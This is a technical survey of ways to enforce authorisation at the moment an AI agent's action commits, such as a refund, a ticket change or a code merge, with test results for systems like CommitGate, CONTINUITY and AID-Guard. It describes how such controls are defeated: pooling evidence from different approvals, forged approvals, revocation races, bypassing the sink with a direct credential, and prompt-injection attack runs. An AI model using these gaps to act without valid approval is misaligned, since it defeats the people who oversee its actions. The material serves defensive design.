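Santos-Grueiro gives an example in which Coherent is the only condition that fails. An agent wants to change the status of support ticket 42. An approver gives approval 3 while the ticket is at version 7. Somebody then edits the ticket, which moves it to version 8. Approval 4 is for version 8, but the approver later revokes it. Approval 3 remains in force.

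| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 | The two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the approval still live? | Yes | No | Yes, from approval 3 |
| Which version did it cover? | 7 | 8 | 8, from approval 4 |
| Does that match the ticket now? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it authorise the change? | No | No | No, although each fact passes |

Every fact in the last column is genuine and current, yet no live approval covers the ticket at version 8. Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling. It can happen without an attacker if software looks up a live approval and a matching version but doesn't check that they belong together. The rule requires a single justification in which every part holds, but the faulty check also accepts parts that hold only in different justifications.

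To prevent the mix-up, each service signs its fact together with an identifier for the justification it belongs to, and the sink rejects a set of facts whose identifiers differ. A simpler method is to name the version in the approval, as with the pinned order record, so that nobody can pair an approval for version 7 with a fact about version 8.

Zhang and Zhang had already set a similar rule for standing permissions. Each action must be valid under one permission alone, because an agent that combined two narrow permissions might be able to do something that neither covers. Santos-Grueiro extends the idea to facts held by different services. He has seen pooling only in cases he constructed, and none of the 17 advisories he collected describes it, so there is no evidence yet that it has caused harm in a product.

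### How CommitGate selects a justification

Santos-Grueiro wrote a program called CommitGate to apply the rule. It runs in front of the sink and uses adapters, small pieces of code written for each service, to fetch signed facts directly from the services that own them. The agent can pass along justification identifiers, but it cannot supply or alter the facts.

1. The adapter puts the candidate justifications in order.
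2. CommitGate checks whether the first candidate has every required part. If not, it notes that evidence is missing and moves to the next.
3. For a complete candidate, it authenticates the facts, looks up the current state and evaluates the formula.
4. At the first valid candidate, it stops searching and calls the sink.
5. If no candidate is valid, it refuses the action and reports whether evidence was missing or was present but stale or mismatched.
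6. The sink repeats the selection in the same atomic step as the write.

The order of the candidates determines which approval the sink records and, if that approval is single-use, uses up. The order does not affect safety.

Without step 6, an approver could withdraw approval between CommitGate's response and the write. A service that owns both the approval and the ticket can prevent this by locking both records until the write completes, or by making the write conditional on both being unchanged. For a code release, Santos-Grueiro's sink checks the approval's state and the target's old state in a single Git transaction.

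Repeating the whole selection also avoids some unnecessary refusals. Suppose two approvals are valid, CommitGate chooses one, and the approver then revokes that one. A sink that checks only the chosen approval refuses the action, while a sink that selects again finds the other approval and commits. Both are safe, but the second doesn't require anyone to approve the action again.

A sink that performs every check itself doesn't need CommitGate for safety, but CommitGate can still refuse actions earlier and report more clearly what was missing. Companies can also write the rule in an existing policy language. Santos-Grueiro expressed it in Cedar, and all 30 of his test decisions matched CommitGate's. But Cedar only makes the decision, so other code still has to look up the facts, and the sink still has to act on the decision atomically.

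The lamp refund commits when the payment service sends the request to the card provider. The service can check authority and mark the refund as sent in one database step, but it still needs idempotency keys and lookups to handle a lost reply.

### Reservations between services

The approval and the record it covers often belong to different services. A ticket service, for example, can lock its own ticket, but it can't stop someone from revoking an approval in another database. Someone may revoke the approval after the ticket service checks it but before it updates the ticket.

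CommitGate handles this with a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact effect:

1. The approval service checks the justification that CommitGate selected. It then issues a reservation that names the approval, the policy version, the effect, the ticket's version, an expiry time and a one-time number.
2. The ticket service verifies the reservation and compares it with the request and the ticket.
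3. In one atomic step, the ticket service changes the ticket and marks the one-time number as used.

The ticket service no longer needs a new response from the approval service, because the reservation carries the authority. However, this introduces the same delay of up to τ + 2ε already mentioned for short-lived permissions, where τ is the lifetime and ε the largest error of either clock. The clock error counts twice because the two clocks can be wrong in opposite directions. If the approval service issues the reservation at true time t and its clock is ε fast, it writes the expiry as t + τ + ε. If the ticket service's clock is ε slow, it shows that time only at true time t + τ + 2ε.

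With a lifetime of 5 seconds and clocks accurate to 0.1 seconds, the delay can reach 5.2 seconds. If an approver withdraws approval one second after the reservation is issued, the change can still go through for another 4.2 seconds. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the clocks of two cloud machines differed by at most an estimated 0.85 milliseconds, so on well-synchronised machines the lifetime accounts for almost all of the maximum delay.

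The approval service checks dependencies and the permitted path only when it issues the reservation. If an operator cancels the job a moment later, the reservation still works. For a withdrawal to take effect at once, the approval service would have to be able to revoke reservations, or the services would have to commit the change together.

### The enforcement tests

Santos-Grueiro compared four defences on three small systems: a browser service, a ticket service and a service that publishes the work of several agents. Each system ran eight cases, four with valid authority and four without. That makes 24 cases for each defence, of which 12 should commit.

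The first defence did no checking. The second rechecked the resource just before the write. The third used a protected sink that applied the full rule atomically, and the fourth put CommitGate in front of that sink. All four committed the 12 authorised cases. The table shows the number of unauthorised commits.

| Unauthorised case, run on three systems | No check | Resource recheck | Protected sink, with or without CommitGate |
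|---|---|---|---|
| Something changed before the check | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Something changed after the check | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Forged evidence | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Missing evidence | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 0 |

The recheck stopped only three of the 12. It failed every time the change came after the check, the same race condition long known in Unix. It also let all the forged evidence through, because confirming that a resource is genuine and at the expected version doesn't establish that the approval is genuine.

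The zeros are less informative than the nine because the sink enforces the same rule that the scoring program uses to decide what is authorised. A correct sink therefore scores zero by design. Each case ran only once per defence, without a language model. The result confirms that the code implements the rule, but it does not show how many real failures the rule would prevent.

Tests in which Santos-Grueiro weakened the rule help show which parts of it matter. When approvals named only a version of the approval state, and not the whole effect, the protected sinks accepted approvals given for a different action, even with an atomic check in place. Putting the whole effect into the signed approval took 30 lines of code and stopped all six of these cases. In another test, when he made CommitGate's source of current facts report false values, the first check passed on all three systems and every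 effect that followed was unauthorised.

The tests with separate approval and ticket services covered four cases and five defences. Five language models each produced the request three times for every combination of case and defence, for 300 runs. The ticket stayed at version 7 throughout, and only the approval changed.

| Case | No check | Ticket version check | Client rechecks both services | Recheck before a staged write | CommitGate with a reservation |
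|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | Commits | Commits | Commits | Commits | Commits |
| The approval ends before the check | Unauthorised | Unauthorised | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The approval ends after the check | Unauthorised | Unauthorised | Unauthorised | Unauthorised | Refuses |
| One approval ends, a fresh one exists | Commits | Commits | Commits | Commits | Commits |

Although the version check was atomic, it did not catch either unauthorised case, because the ticket itself never changed. Rechecking both services helped only if the approval had already ended when the recheck ran.

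All 15 runs of each combination had the same outcome, but the 300 runs are more like 20 tests, because the models only copied out a prepared request before anything changed and the defence handled every later step. Whenever the approval ended, it ended before the approval service issued a reservation, so the tests between real services never exercised the delay of τ + 2ε. Santos-Grueiro tested revocation during a reservation's lifetime only on a simulated clock.

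He also added CommitGate to LangChain without changing LangChain's code. In a scripted set of 12 cases plus a control, LangChain alone carried out all 14 writes, eight of them without authority. With CommitGate, the software refused six attempts before the tool ran and three more at the ticket service, including one whose approval was withdrawn after the first check. Writes with a valid approval still went through, including a call that a reviewer had edited and one that a second approver covered after the first had withdrawn. When models chose the tools themselves, they attempted 131 writes. The software applied all 62 that had a current, exact approval and refused the other 69.

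A test with Atomix, a system that coordinates when agents' changes may take effect, shows that a change can be ready without being authorised. When Atomix checked only the resource, it released ten publications that all met its release conditions, but six had no valid approval. When the approval check was added to the same database transaction, Atomix released only the four authorised publications.

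### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro also proved properties of the rule in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. The main result is that every effect in the sink's record had a valid justification at the moment it committed. Another is that a reservation works only once and only for the effect it names. The proofs cover a simplified model of the system, and they hold under these assumptions:

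- every protected effect passes through the sink
- the check and the write are one indivisible step
- the policy lists every fact that matters to the decision
- the services that issue facts are honest, never reuse an identifier and issue at most one fact of each kind per justification
- nobody can forge a signature
- for reservations, each clock is within ε of the correct time

Twenty of the 139 theorems are counterexamples that show what goes wrong without a particular check or assumption. For instance, if a worker can write to the database directly, it can commit a change nobody authorised, however good the sink is. If the policy omits a relevant fact, an atomic sink can commit a change the company meant to forbid.

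The proofs do not show that the Python programs behave like the model or recover correctly from a crash. The two prototypes with separate services also do not meet the assumption about honest facts. This assumption requires each premise to specify the ticket version at which the approver decided. In the tests with 300 runs, each premise instead specified the version the agent had seen, which the tests set equal to the approver's version. A company that copied this arrangement would need to take the version from the approval record.

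### Keeping credentials away from the agent

The assumption a company is most likely to break is that every effect passes through the sink. If the agent or its worker holds its own payment credential, it can call the provider directly and bypass any check at the sink.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* centres its design on this check. Only the broker can obtain credentials for changing production systems. An agent proposes a change, a separate service certifies it, and the broker checks the certificate again when the change is due. In the paper's example, an agent proposes opening a firewall port. The certificate is genuine, but somebody has since removed the part of the network it refers to, so the broker rejects the change.

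The broker checks the signature, expiry, policy version, any revocation and the current state of the target, and confirms that the certificate matches the request and has not already been used. It refuses the request if it cannot reach the service that lists revocations. It also checks whether the platform can confine a credential to the certified change. If a payment provider could issue only a credential good for any refund, the broker would refuse to obtain one unless a proxy the broker controlled could enforce the amount. If every check passes, the broker obtains a short-lived credential, makes the change itself and signs a record of the outcome.

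This is a stronger answer to the bypass problem than CommitGate, which assumes a protected path. The final check is weaker in one respect, because the target's state can change after the broker checks it and before the broker calls the cloud service, unless the service accepts a condition with the call. As the paper defines revocation, a certificate is valid only if its revocation number equals the current global number, so raising that number to cancel one certificate also cancels every other one that is waiting.

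If the broker crashes when it may already have made the call, it treats the certificate as used, and the agent has to apply for a new one. For a firewall rule, the broker can check whether the port is already open. But it has no similar way to detect a refund that is still on its way to the provider, so a new certificate could lead to a second payment.

The researchers tested a prototype on Amazon's cloud and on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The guarantee holds only if the operator configures those platforms to reject everyone except the broker. It does not cover the emergency accounts that human administrators use, which the operator has to control separately.

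Fatmi's Faramesh system places its check at the executor, the program that runs the agent's tools. The executor accepts an action only with a signed record that contains the policy version and digests of the action and the relevant state. In tests on one computer, all 10,000 direct calls failed, as did all 10,000 calls through another software route and all 50,000 attempts under an outdated policy.

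Another of Fatmi's figures is hard to reconcile with these. He defines coverage as one minus the share of attempts that executed without a valid record, and he reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation. By that definition, about 7 in 10,000 attempts executed without a valid record. He attributes the difference to faults and malformed requests that the test program injected, but it is unclear whether those actions ran. The tests used an executor built for measurement, so they also do not show whether a company's real tools can be called without going through an executor.

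### Changes between approval and sink

A sink can correctly match a request to its permit and still pay the wrong person if a component changed the request before the permit was issued. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a payment of 5,000 that a policy service approves for "merchant 9". A later component translates that label into a bank account. If the component is faulty or compromised and supplies an attacker's account, a permit issued afterwards will name that account, and the sink will find an exact match.

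Real systems have to translate labels, convert units and route requests to the right tenant, so CONTINUITY allows changes but requires evidence for each one. For example, a trusted directory signs a statement that "merchant 9" stands for a particular account, and the verifier compares the change with that statement. Each component also signs a receipt for what it received and passed on. If the whole chain is valid, the verifier issues a single-use permit for one exact action. Just before the action takes effect, the sink checks the caller, intended service, action and policy, and checks for revocation, expiry and previous use.

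Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, tested 32 kinds of fault, with 20 variations of each, in each of four areas of work. CONTINUITY carried out none of the 2,560 harmful actions. A setup with only a policy service and a final check carried out 65.6% of them, and one with only a permit for the exact action carried out 81.3%. CONTINUITY also completed all 700 harmless tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for a decision.

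The researchers acknowledge that these percentages depend on which faults they chose to include. The variations differ mainly in names and amounts, the tests used no language model, and the effects existed only in the computer's memory. Still, the tests make a good case that checking only the last step misses errors introduced earlier. As a control, the researchers also opened a route around the sink, and the harmful action went through even though every other check still worked.

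Microsoft has adopted a simpler rule for its Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that adds policy enforcement, identity and sandboxing to agents built with the company's Agent Framework (Microsoft, 2026). The project accepted the rule on 13 September 2026 in a design decision called ADR 0030. According to Santos-Grueiro, an approval covers one action and works once, and the software checks it and uses it up in one atomic step. The application is responsible for checking facts outside the approval, so if a colleague sends a replacement lamp, the refund stops only if the application checks the order.

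Santos-Grueiro compared these designs with his own on several cases. He ran CONTINUITY's published code unchanged, and it behaved as he had predicted in all 15 tests. He assessed ADR 0030 from its text.

| Case | CONTINUITY | ADR 0030 | CommitGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The approver has revoked the approval | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The approval is for another action | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
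| The approval is live, but the ticket has changed | Accepts | Left to the application | Refuses |
| Somebody revokes the approval after the first check | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Somebody revokes the original approval after a reservation or permit exists | Refuses | Not stated | Accepts until the reservation expires |
| One approval is stale and another is valid | Accepts, if the caller presents the valid one | Not stated | Accepts |

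CONTINUITY does better than CommitGate's reservations when an approver withdraws approval late, because its sink checks for revocation again. This works only if the sink has up-to-date revocation data, which is hard to ensure when the services are separate. CommitGate does better when the ticket has changed, since CONTINUITY let a permit for version 7 run on version 8. A company could combine the two by adding a version check to CONTINUITY's sink. Tong and colleagues' AID-Guard also ends with an atomic claim just before the effect.

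A less favourable result for CommitGate comes from a competing design called BSC-R. Its developer wrote his own version of Santos-Grueiro's rule and reported invalid commits in 44.5% of cases, compared with none for CONTINUITY. Santos-Grueiro replies that this version used a different policy and a different sink, and that the attacks included faults in where values came from and how components transformed them, which his rule does not cover by itself. If so, the result is weak evidence about his code, but it still suggests that a check at the commit may not catch errors made upstream.

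### Das's execution-finality drafts

Das argues for the same principle in two Internet-Drafts. *Execution Finality for Agentic AI* (Das, 2026) requires the sink to reconstruct the pending action from what is about to run, including the tool, arguments, destination and recipient, and compare the result with the authorisation. The sink must not rely on another component's description of the action. Two separate protected components must also have produced matching evidence, one when the request was prepared and one when it was validated, so that breaking into one is not enough.

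The sample procedure in Das's other draft, *Tool Selection Is Not Execution*, is less strict. Its sink recomputes the digest of the arguments, but it compares the permission with the destination in the stored request, so the comparison still succeeds if the connection leads elsewhere. The procedure also uses up the permission in the same atomic step as the tool call, which is not possible for a card payment through an outside provider.

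*Execution Finality for Agentic AI* makes the tenant optional in its data formats, and the permission that the sink receives has no field for it. A refund would be protected from going to the wrong tenant only if the operation's digest included the tenant. Anyone who implements the draft for a shared service should require the digest to include it.

Both drafts are Das's individual proposals, and the IETF has not endorsed either. Neither reports an implementation, a test or a measurement, so they give no figures to support the claim that the final check adds little delay. Das also reports 32 related patent filings in India and 11 under the international patent system, which a company would want to examine before building on his design.

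### Which check stops which failure

Commit-time authorisation alone does not prevent replay. An approval for one refund that is still valid can satisfy the rule twice, unless the policy makes the first payment use it up. The table therefore lists single use as a separate check, along with the service's name and the tenant, which many requests omit. A dash means the check does not address the failure.

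| Check at the payment service | Changed parameters | Replay | Wrong endpoint | Wrong tenant | Stale authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request matches the approved one exactly | Stops it | – | Only if the request names the service and the service compares that name with its own | Only if the request names the tenant and the service pays from that tenant's account | – |
| The proof names this service as its audience | – | – | Stops it, if the name is specific to this service | – | – |
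| The approval, the account and the order all belong to one tenant | – | – | – | Stops it | – |
| The decision permits one use, which the service claims atomically | – | Stops it, if retries to the provider keep the same key | – | – | – |
| The approval is live under the current policy | – | – | – | – | Stops it after a revocation, an expiry or a tightened policy |
| The facts behind the decision are current | Stops it if a reference now points to something else | Only once the order record shows the first payment | – | – | Stops it if the order has changed |
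| Earlier steps are complete and the worker may still act | – | – | – | – | Stops it if the operator has cancelled the job |

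## Costs and limits of the final check

A payment service that runs all of these checks takes a little longer to process each refund, and it refuses some refunds that the supervisor still wants paid. In the published measurements, the refusals are a much bigger drawback than the delay.

### Delay

Santos-Grueiro compared the speed of CommitGate, his program for selecting a valid justification before the sink acts, with that of a simpler program that made the same decisions from the same evidence. CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the median time for this first decision. The complete path to a finished write took 47 to 57 milliseconds, of which CommitGate accounted for less than 1 millisecond on average.

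Both programs checked authority, so the difference between them includes only the overhead of CommitGate's general-purpose code, not the overhead of checking. A company that checks nothing today would have to add the first decision and a reservation from the approval service, which together took about 30 milliseconds on a desktop computer. Few people would notice this delay in an agent that takes several seconds to choose an action.

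AID-Guard, which follows a payment from approval to recovery, is much slower. Tong and colleagues measured a median of 6.8 seconds for a protected call in an unoptimised prototype, compared with 2.9 seconds for the same call without protection. The provider's work took about 25 milliseconds, and most of the added time went on repeated authority checks and writes to disk. Four extra seconds make no difference to a refund that has waited 20 minutes, but they would add more than three minutes to a task with 50 protected calls.

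Delay also limits how short a reservation's lifetime can be. When Santos-Grueiro ran 16 workers inside one client program, the median reservation took 342 milliseconds to reach the ticket service, so almost every reservation with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds expired unused. With a separate program for each worker, the median fell to about 21 milliseconds and at least 95% of the writes finished in time. A lifetime of 300 milliseconds raised this to more than 99%. Developers who shorten the lifetime so that withdrawals take effect sooner should first measure the delay under heavy load.

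### Sixteen workers and one ticket

In the same tests, 16 workers each obtained a valid reservation for the same version of the same ticket and tried to write at once. The first write changed the ticket's version, which made the other 15 reservations obsolete, so only 6.25% of the writes succeeded. With four workers sharing a ticket, 25% succeeded. When each of the 16 workers had its own ticket, every write succeeded within the reservation's ten-second lifetime. A longer lifetime cannot help on a shared ticket, because the version change invalidates the reservations before they expire.

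The 15 refusals are correct if all the workers want to set the ticket's status, since each approval assumed a status that no longer holds. If they only want to add comments, the refusals are unnecessary, and they can multiply. Suppose every refused worker gets a fresh approval and they all try again together. For n workers, the number of approvals is

n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1) / 2

With 16 workers, this takes 136 approvals for 16 changes. A queue that lets one worker at a time request approval for a ticket would need only 16 approvals, but the last worker would wait longer.

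### How much of the record to bind

Contention is one cause of false refusals. Another is an approval that covers the whole record's version, which even a corrected delivery address invalidates.

The nine harmless cases that service-wide counters blocked in Santos-Grueiro's tests came from three kinds of change on three systems: replacing the approval of a different action, replacing one of two approvals for the same action, and changing an unrelated record. The narrower checks allowed these cases and still blocked all six in which authority had ended. Narrowing the checks therefore did not make them less safe in these tests, but Santos-Grueiro had designed the cases and knew which facts mattered, while a developer has to work that out.

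Let R be the set of facts that matter to the decision and B the set that the approval covers. A change to something in B but not in R causes a false refusal. A change to something in R but not in B lets an unauthorised payment through. If changes to a group of fields arrive at random, once every m minutes on average, the chance of at least one during a wait of w minutes is

1 − e^(−w/m)

Suppose the irrelevant fields on an order change once every four hours on average, and the relevant ones once every 400 hours. Over a 20-minute wait, the chances of a change are 8% and 0.08%. Out of 10,000 refunds of $40, a check on the whole record would needlessly refuse about 800 and correctly stop about eight. If each new approval costs $1 of the supervisor's time, the company spends $800 to save $320. For refunds of $4,000, the same $800 saves about $32,000.

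Binding only the relevant fields would save the $320 without the 800 refusals. But if the developer forgets the field that records a replacement lamp, some of the eight bad refunds go through. Supervisors complain about false refusals, while a refund paid on outdated facts looks like any other refund, so developers will tend to narrow the check too far. A company can look for such refunds by comparing a sample of order records at approval and at payment, including the fields the approval left out. Rates that assume facts change at random understate the danger if an attacker can choose when to change one.

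Separate version numbers avoid some of the trade-off. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which different decisions depend on different parts of the recorded state. Withdrawing an approval can advance one version number and invalidate permissions already issued for particular actions, while the number for the agent's general authority stays the same. The supervisor could then stop the lamp refund without stopping the agent's other work.

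### What exact approvals cost in finished tasks

An approval can also be too narrow for the way an agent works. Tong and colleagues gave two models 48 harmless tasks and allowed only the exact calls in the benchmark's reference solution, once each. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 tasks with this rule and 41 without it, a drop of 43.8 percentage points. Qwen3 Max completed 25 with the rule and 42 without it, a drop of 35.4 points.

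With protection, the two models failed 51 tasks in total, 13 of which they had also failed without it. In 33 of the other 38, the agent called a listed tool with different arguments. Some of these calls may have been reasonable ways to do the task, but the rule permitted only the reference arguments.

The next tests used looser approvals. A "typed" approval lets the agent fill in marked values, split a batch of reads into smaller batches, or ask for fewer results than the limit. One version allowed each call once, and another allowed it three times.

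| Tasks completed, out of 48 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3 Max |
|---|---|---|
| First run, no protection | 41 | 42 |
| First run, exact calls, one use | 20 | 25 |
| Second run, exact calls, one use | 12 | 17 |
| Second run, typed calls, one use | 14 | 18 |
| Second run, typed calls, three uses | 22 | 26 |

In the second run, the typed approval with three uses recovered ten tasks for DeepSeek and nine for Qwen, and none of the 864 attack runs caused harm. Nearly all of the gain came with the extra uses. However, each model completed eight fewer tasks under the exact rule in the second run than in the first, a drop almost as large as the gain. The second run also had no unprotected condition, so it cannot show what share of the original loss the typed approvals recover.

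These rules applied to reading data as well as changing it. A refund system that requires approval only for payments would let an agent search the orders in an unexpected way, so fewer tasks would probably fail. It should still limit each approval to one use, because using the lamp approval three times would pay the customer $120.

### Gaps that a correct sink leaves open

The final check protects only effects that pass through the sink, so a company has to look for routes around it. Tong and colleagues listed 39 possible routes in their test system, including credentials, network addresses and administrative functions. They confirmed that 20 were protected and 19 did not exist in that system. As a control, they gave a separate program its own credential, and it made the same change without passing through AID-Guard. A company can check its own systems the same way, but every new tool may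 add a route.

The sink also has to rely on the services that report approvals and versions. Even without an attacker, if a faulty approval service reuses an identifier or attaches version 8 to an approval given at version 7, Santos-Grueiro's rule can accept an effect that nobody authorised. AID-Guard limits such damage by giving each role its own key, so someone who steals the key that confirms the user's presence can fake that confirmation but cannot create the user's original authorisation. But an attacker who controls the central store of approvals can defeat the whole system.

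An incomplete policy is harder to detect because what it misses may be a combination of actions. Zhang and Zhang give the example of an agent that adds a software component and later edits a configuration file. The policy permits both steps, but together they open a network connection that neither would open alone. A sink that checks each step separately approves both, so the policy also has to limit what the steps can do together.

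### What a success response establishes

Even with a complete policy, developers can put the final check too early. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) followed authorised work through the code host GitHub, Kubernetes, and the messaging systems NATS and Kafka. He held back a piece of work after its authorisation, changed the permission or the data, waited for the system to report success, and then released the work.

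| What the system reported | What the report established | What the earlier work still did | What prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub merged a proposed code change | Some version of the change went in | Merged a version newer than the approved one, in 25 of 25 tests | Naming the approved version in the merge request |
| Kubernetes deleted a permission and refused a new request | New requests could not use the permission | Saved its change, in 30 of 30 tests | Checking the permission again before saving |
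| NATS had no stored or pending messages | The message store was empty | Published its result from a program that already had the message, in 30 of 30 tests | Waiting for that program to finish |
| Kafka had completed the removal of a permission | The removal was on record, but some servers might not have applied it yet | Wrote its data through a server that had not applied the removal, in 10 of 10 tests | Waiting until every server had applied the removal and earlier requests had finished |

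With the fixes in the last column, none of the forbidden effects occurred and all the legitimate test work finished. Santos-Grueiro chose the systems for their variety and deliberately delayed the work, so the counts show that these failures can happen but don't measure how often they do. The Kubernetes fix leaves a short gap between the second check and the save because they are separate steps.

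In the Kafka case, he first assumed that the danger ended once every server had applied the removal, and his model was correct up to that point. But when he held back a request that had already passed the permission check and released it after that point, it still wrote its data, so the real commit came later than he had assumed. A mathematical proof about the earlier point would not have revealed this. Moving the protection to the actual write reduced throughput by 18.9% with 32 programs writing at once and by 15.0% with 128, although other activity on the test machine may have affected these figures.

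The GitHub failure came from the MCP tool. GitHub's own interface lets the caller name the approved version as a condition of the merge, but the tested tool offered no such option. More checking by the agent cannot make up for this, because a new version can still arrive after the last check. Suppose the agent reads the version one last time and it is still the approved one. If nothing changes afterwards, the agent should merge, but if somebody adds a new version a moment later, it should refuse. The agent sees the same information in both cases, so any choice it makes is wrong in one of them.

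Santos-Grueiro then traced one important control for each of 20 operations. The programming libraries kept all 20 controls, but the tools built on them kept only 11, omitted two, weakened two and moved five to a different point in the process. Anyone who connects an agent to a tool should compare the tool with the provider's own interface, and use that interface directly if the tool omits a control.

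If the provider's interface has no conditional write, the company can shorten the gap between its last check and the provider's action but cannot close it. If the provider also has no reliable status query, the company cannot tell whether the action happened when a reply is lost. In the refund example, a message that the worker's access has ended may mean only that the provider will accept no new requests. Before relying on that message, the company needs to know what happens to a refund the provider has already accepted.

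### Identical actions with different histories

The argument for a final check depends largely on comparing the action about to run with the one somebody authorised. *Same Action, Different Justification*, a study for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests what a defence can infer from the action alone. It uses pairs of runs that end in the same action, with the same tool, target and parameters, but only one run in each pair reached that action by a justified path.

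Keyword filters separated none of the pairs, because a program that sees only the action must give the same answer to two identical actions. A language model that also saw the user's input separated two of the five kinds of pair, those in which the input revealed what the user wanted. It separated none of the other three in the main test. When the difference was whether anyone could verify the chain of steps back to the user, it usually allowed both actions. Three stronger models also failed on this kind of pair.

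The study's own system, CCA, separated all five kinds with a median delay of 0.1 milliseconds. It received trusted records of where a request came from, what authority each agent had passed on, and whether the audit trail was complete. The pairs differed in these respects, so the perfect score mostly shows that the missing information was enough to tell them apart. CCA cannot detect false content that travels along a valid path, and it does not handle evidence that depends on conditions.

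These results show that a check cannot judge an action by its contents alone. They are less of a problem for a payment service that compares the lamp refund with the supervisor's signed approval, because the approval is itself evidence of the path that led to the refund request. If the approval is genuine, covers this exact refund and has not been used, the service can pay without knowing how the agent arrived at the request.

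The comparison is weaker under a standing permission. Suppose the refund agent may pay up to $50 without asking, and it has a second agent look up orders. If the second agent requests a $40 refund, the request can be identical to one from the refund agent, and it also fits the permission. The payment service can refuse the request only if it also receives a trusted record of which agent made it and what authority that agent had. CommitGate's condition that the worker or branch must still be allowed to act covers part of this, if the policy requires it.

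### When simpler measures are enough

For some actions, a full final check does more harm than good. Tong and colleagues also tested Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that a model can tell it apart from instructions. With DeepSeek under Spotlighting, none of 144 attack runs succeeded, and the agent completed 41 of 48 harmless tasks, as many as without protection. AID-Guard also stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 20 tasks. Only one attack succeeded without protection, so there was little to stop. But when the researchers directly asked Qwen to make the harmful calls in 44 cases, 29 caused harm under Spotlighting and none did under AID-Guard.

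Short token lifetimes add little overhead and limit how long a withdrawn permission keeps working. They are enough when a few minutes of outdated authority would do little damage. They don't protect against a changed amount or the wrong tenant, since both can happen within a second of approval.

Narrow scopes limit what an agent can do with an old approval. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) tested attacks on agents that had completed 64 harmless tasks, and compared several ways of carrying approvals forward. If an approval covered an operation in general, the agent could repeat that operation with other arguments or on other resources. A policy that required the current task to justify each exact resource blocked the harmful actions in the test. Choosing the scope beforehand is difficult because, as the Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview*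 points out, nobody can fully know which permissions an agent will need. If the scope is too narrow, the agent keeps stopping, and its operator may respond by granting far more permissions than the task requires.

Whether an action can be undone is the best guide to where approval belongs. The UT Austin slides place the approval check where effects become shared or irreversible, so an agent can work freely on a private copy until then. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that code projects have detailed records of changes and can restore an earlier version, while customer-service actions may involve money, identity and other people's travel. But undoing an action may not undo everything that followed. A developer can restore the old code in a minute, but customers may already have installed the new version.

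| Action | Are short lifetimes, narrow scopes and an undo function enough? |
|---|---|
| Drafting a reply or editing a private copy of code | Yes, because a later step has to send or publish the result |
| Changing the status of an internal ticket | Usually, unless the change triggers a message or a payment |
| Reading confidential customer data | Only in part, because nobody can undo a disclosure |
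| Publishing software, sending a message or paying a large sum | No, because the effect quickly leaves the company's control |

A $40 refund is a borderline case. At the rates in the earlier example, a company that skipped the check on the order record would make about eight mistaken payments in 10,000, costing $320, and might reasonably accept that loss. It would still need to check the amount, the tenant and the single use of the approval, because without those checks a mistake could cost more than $40.
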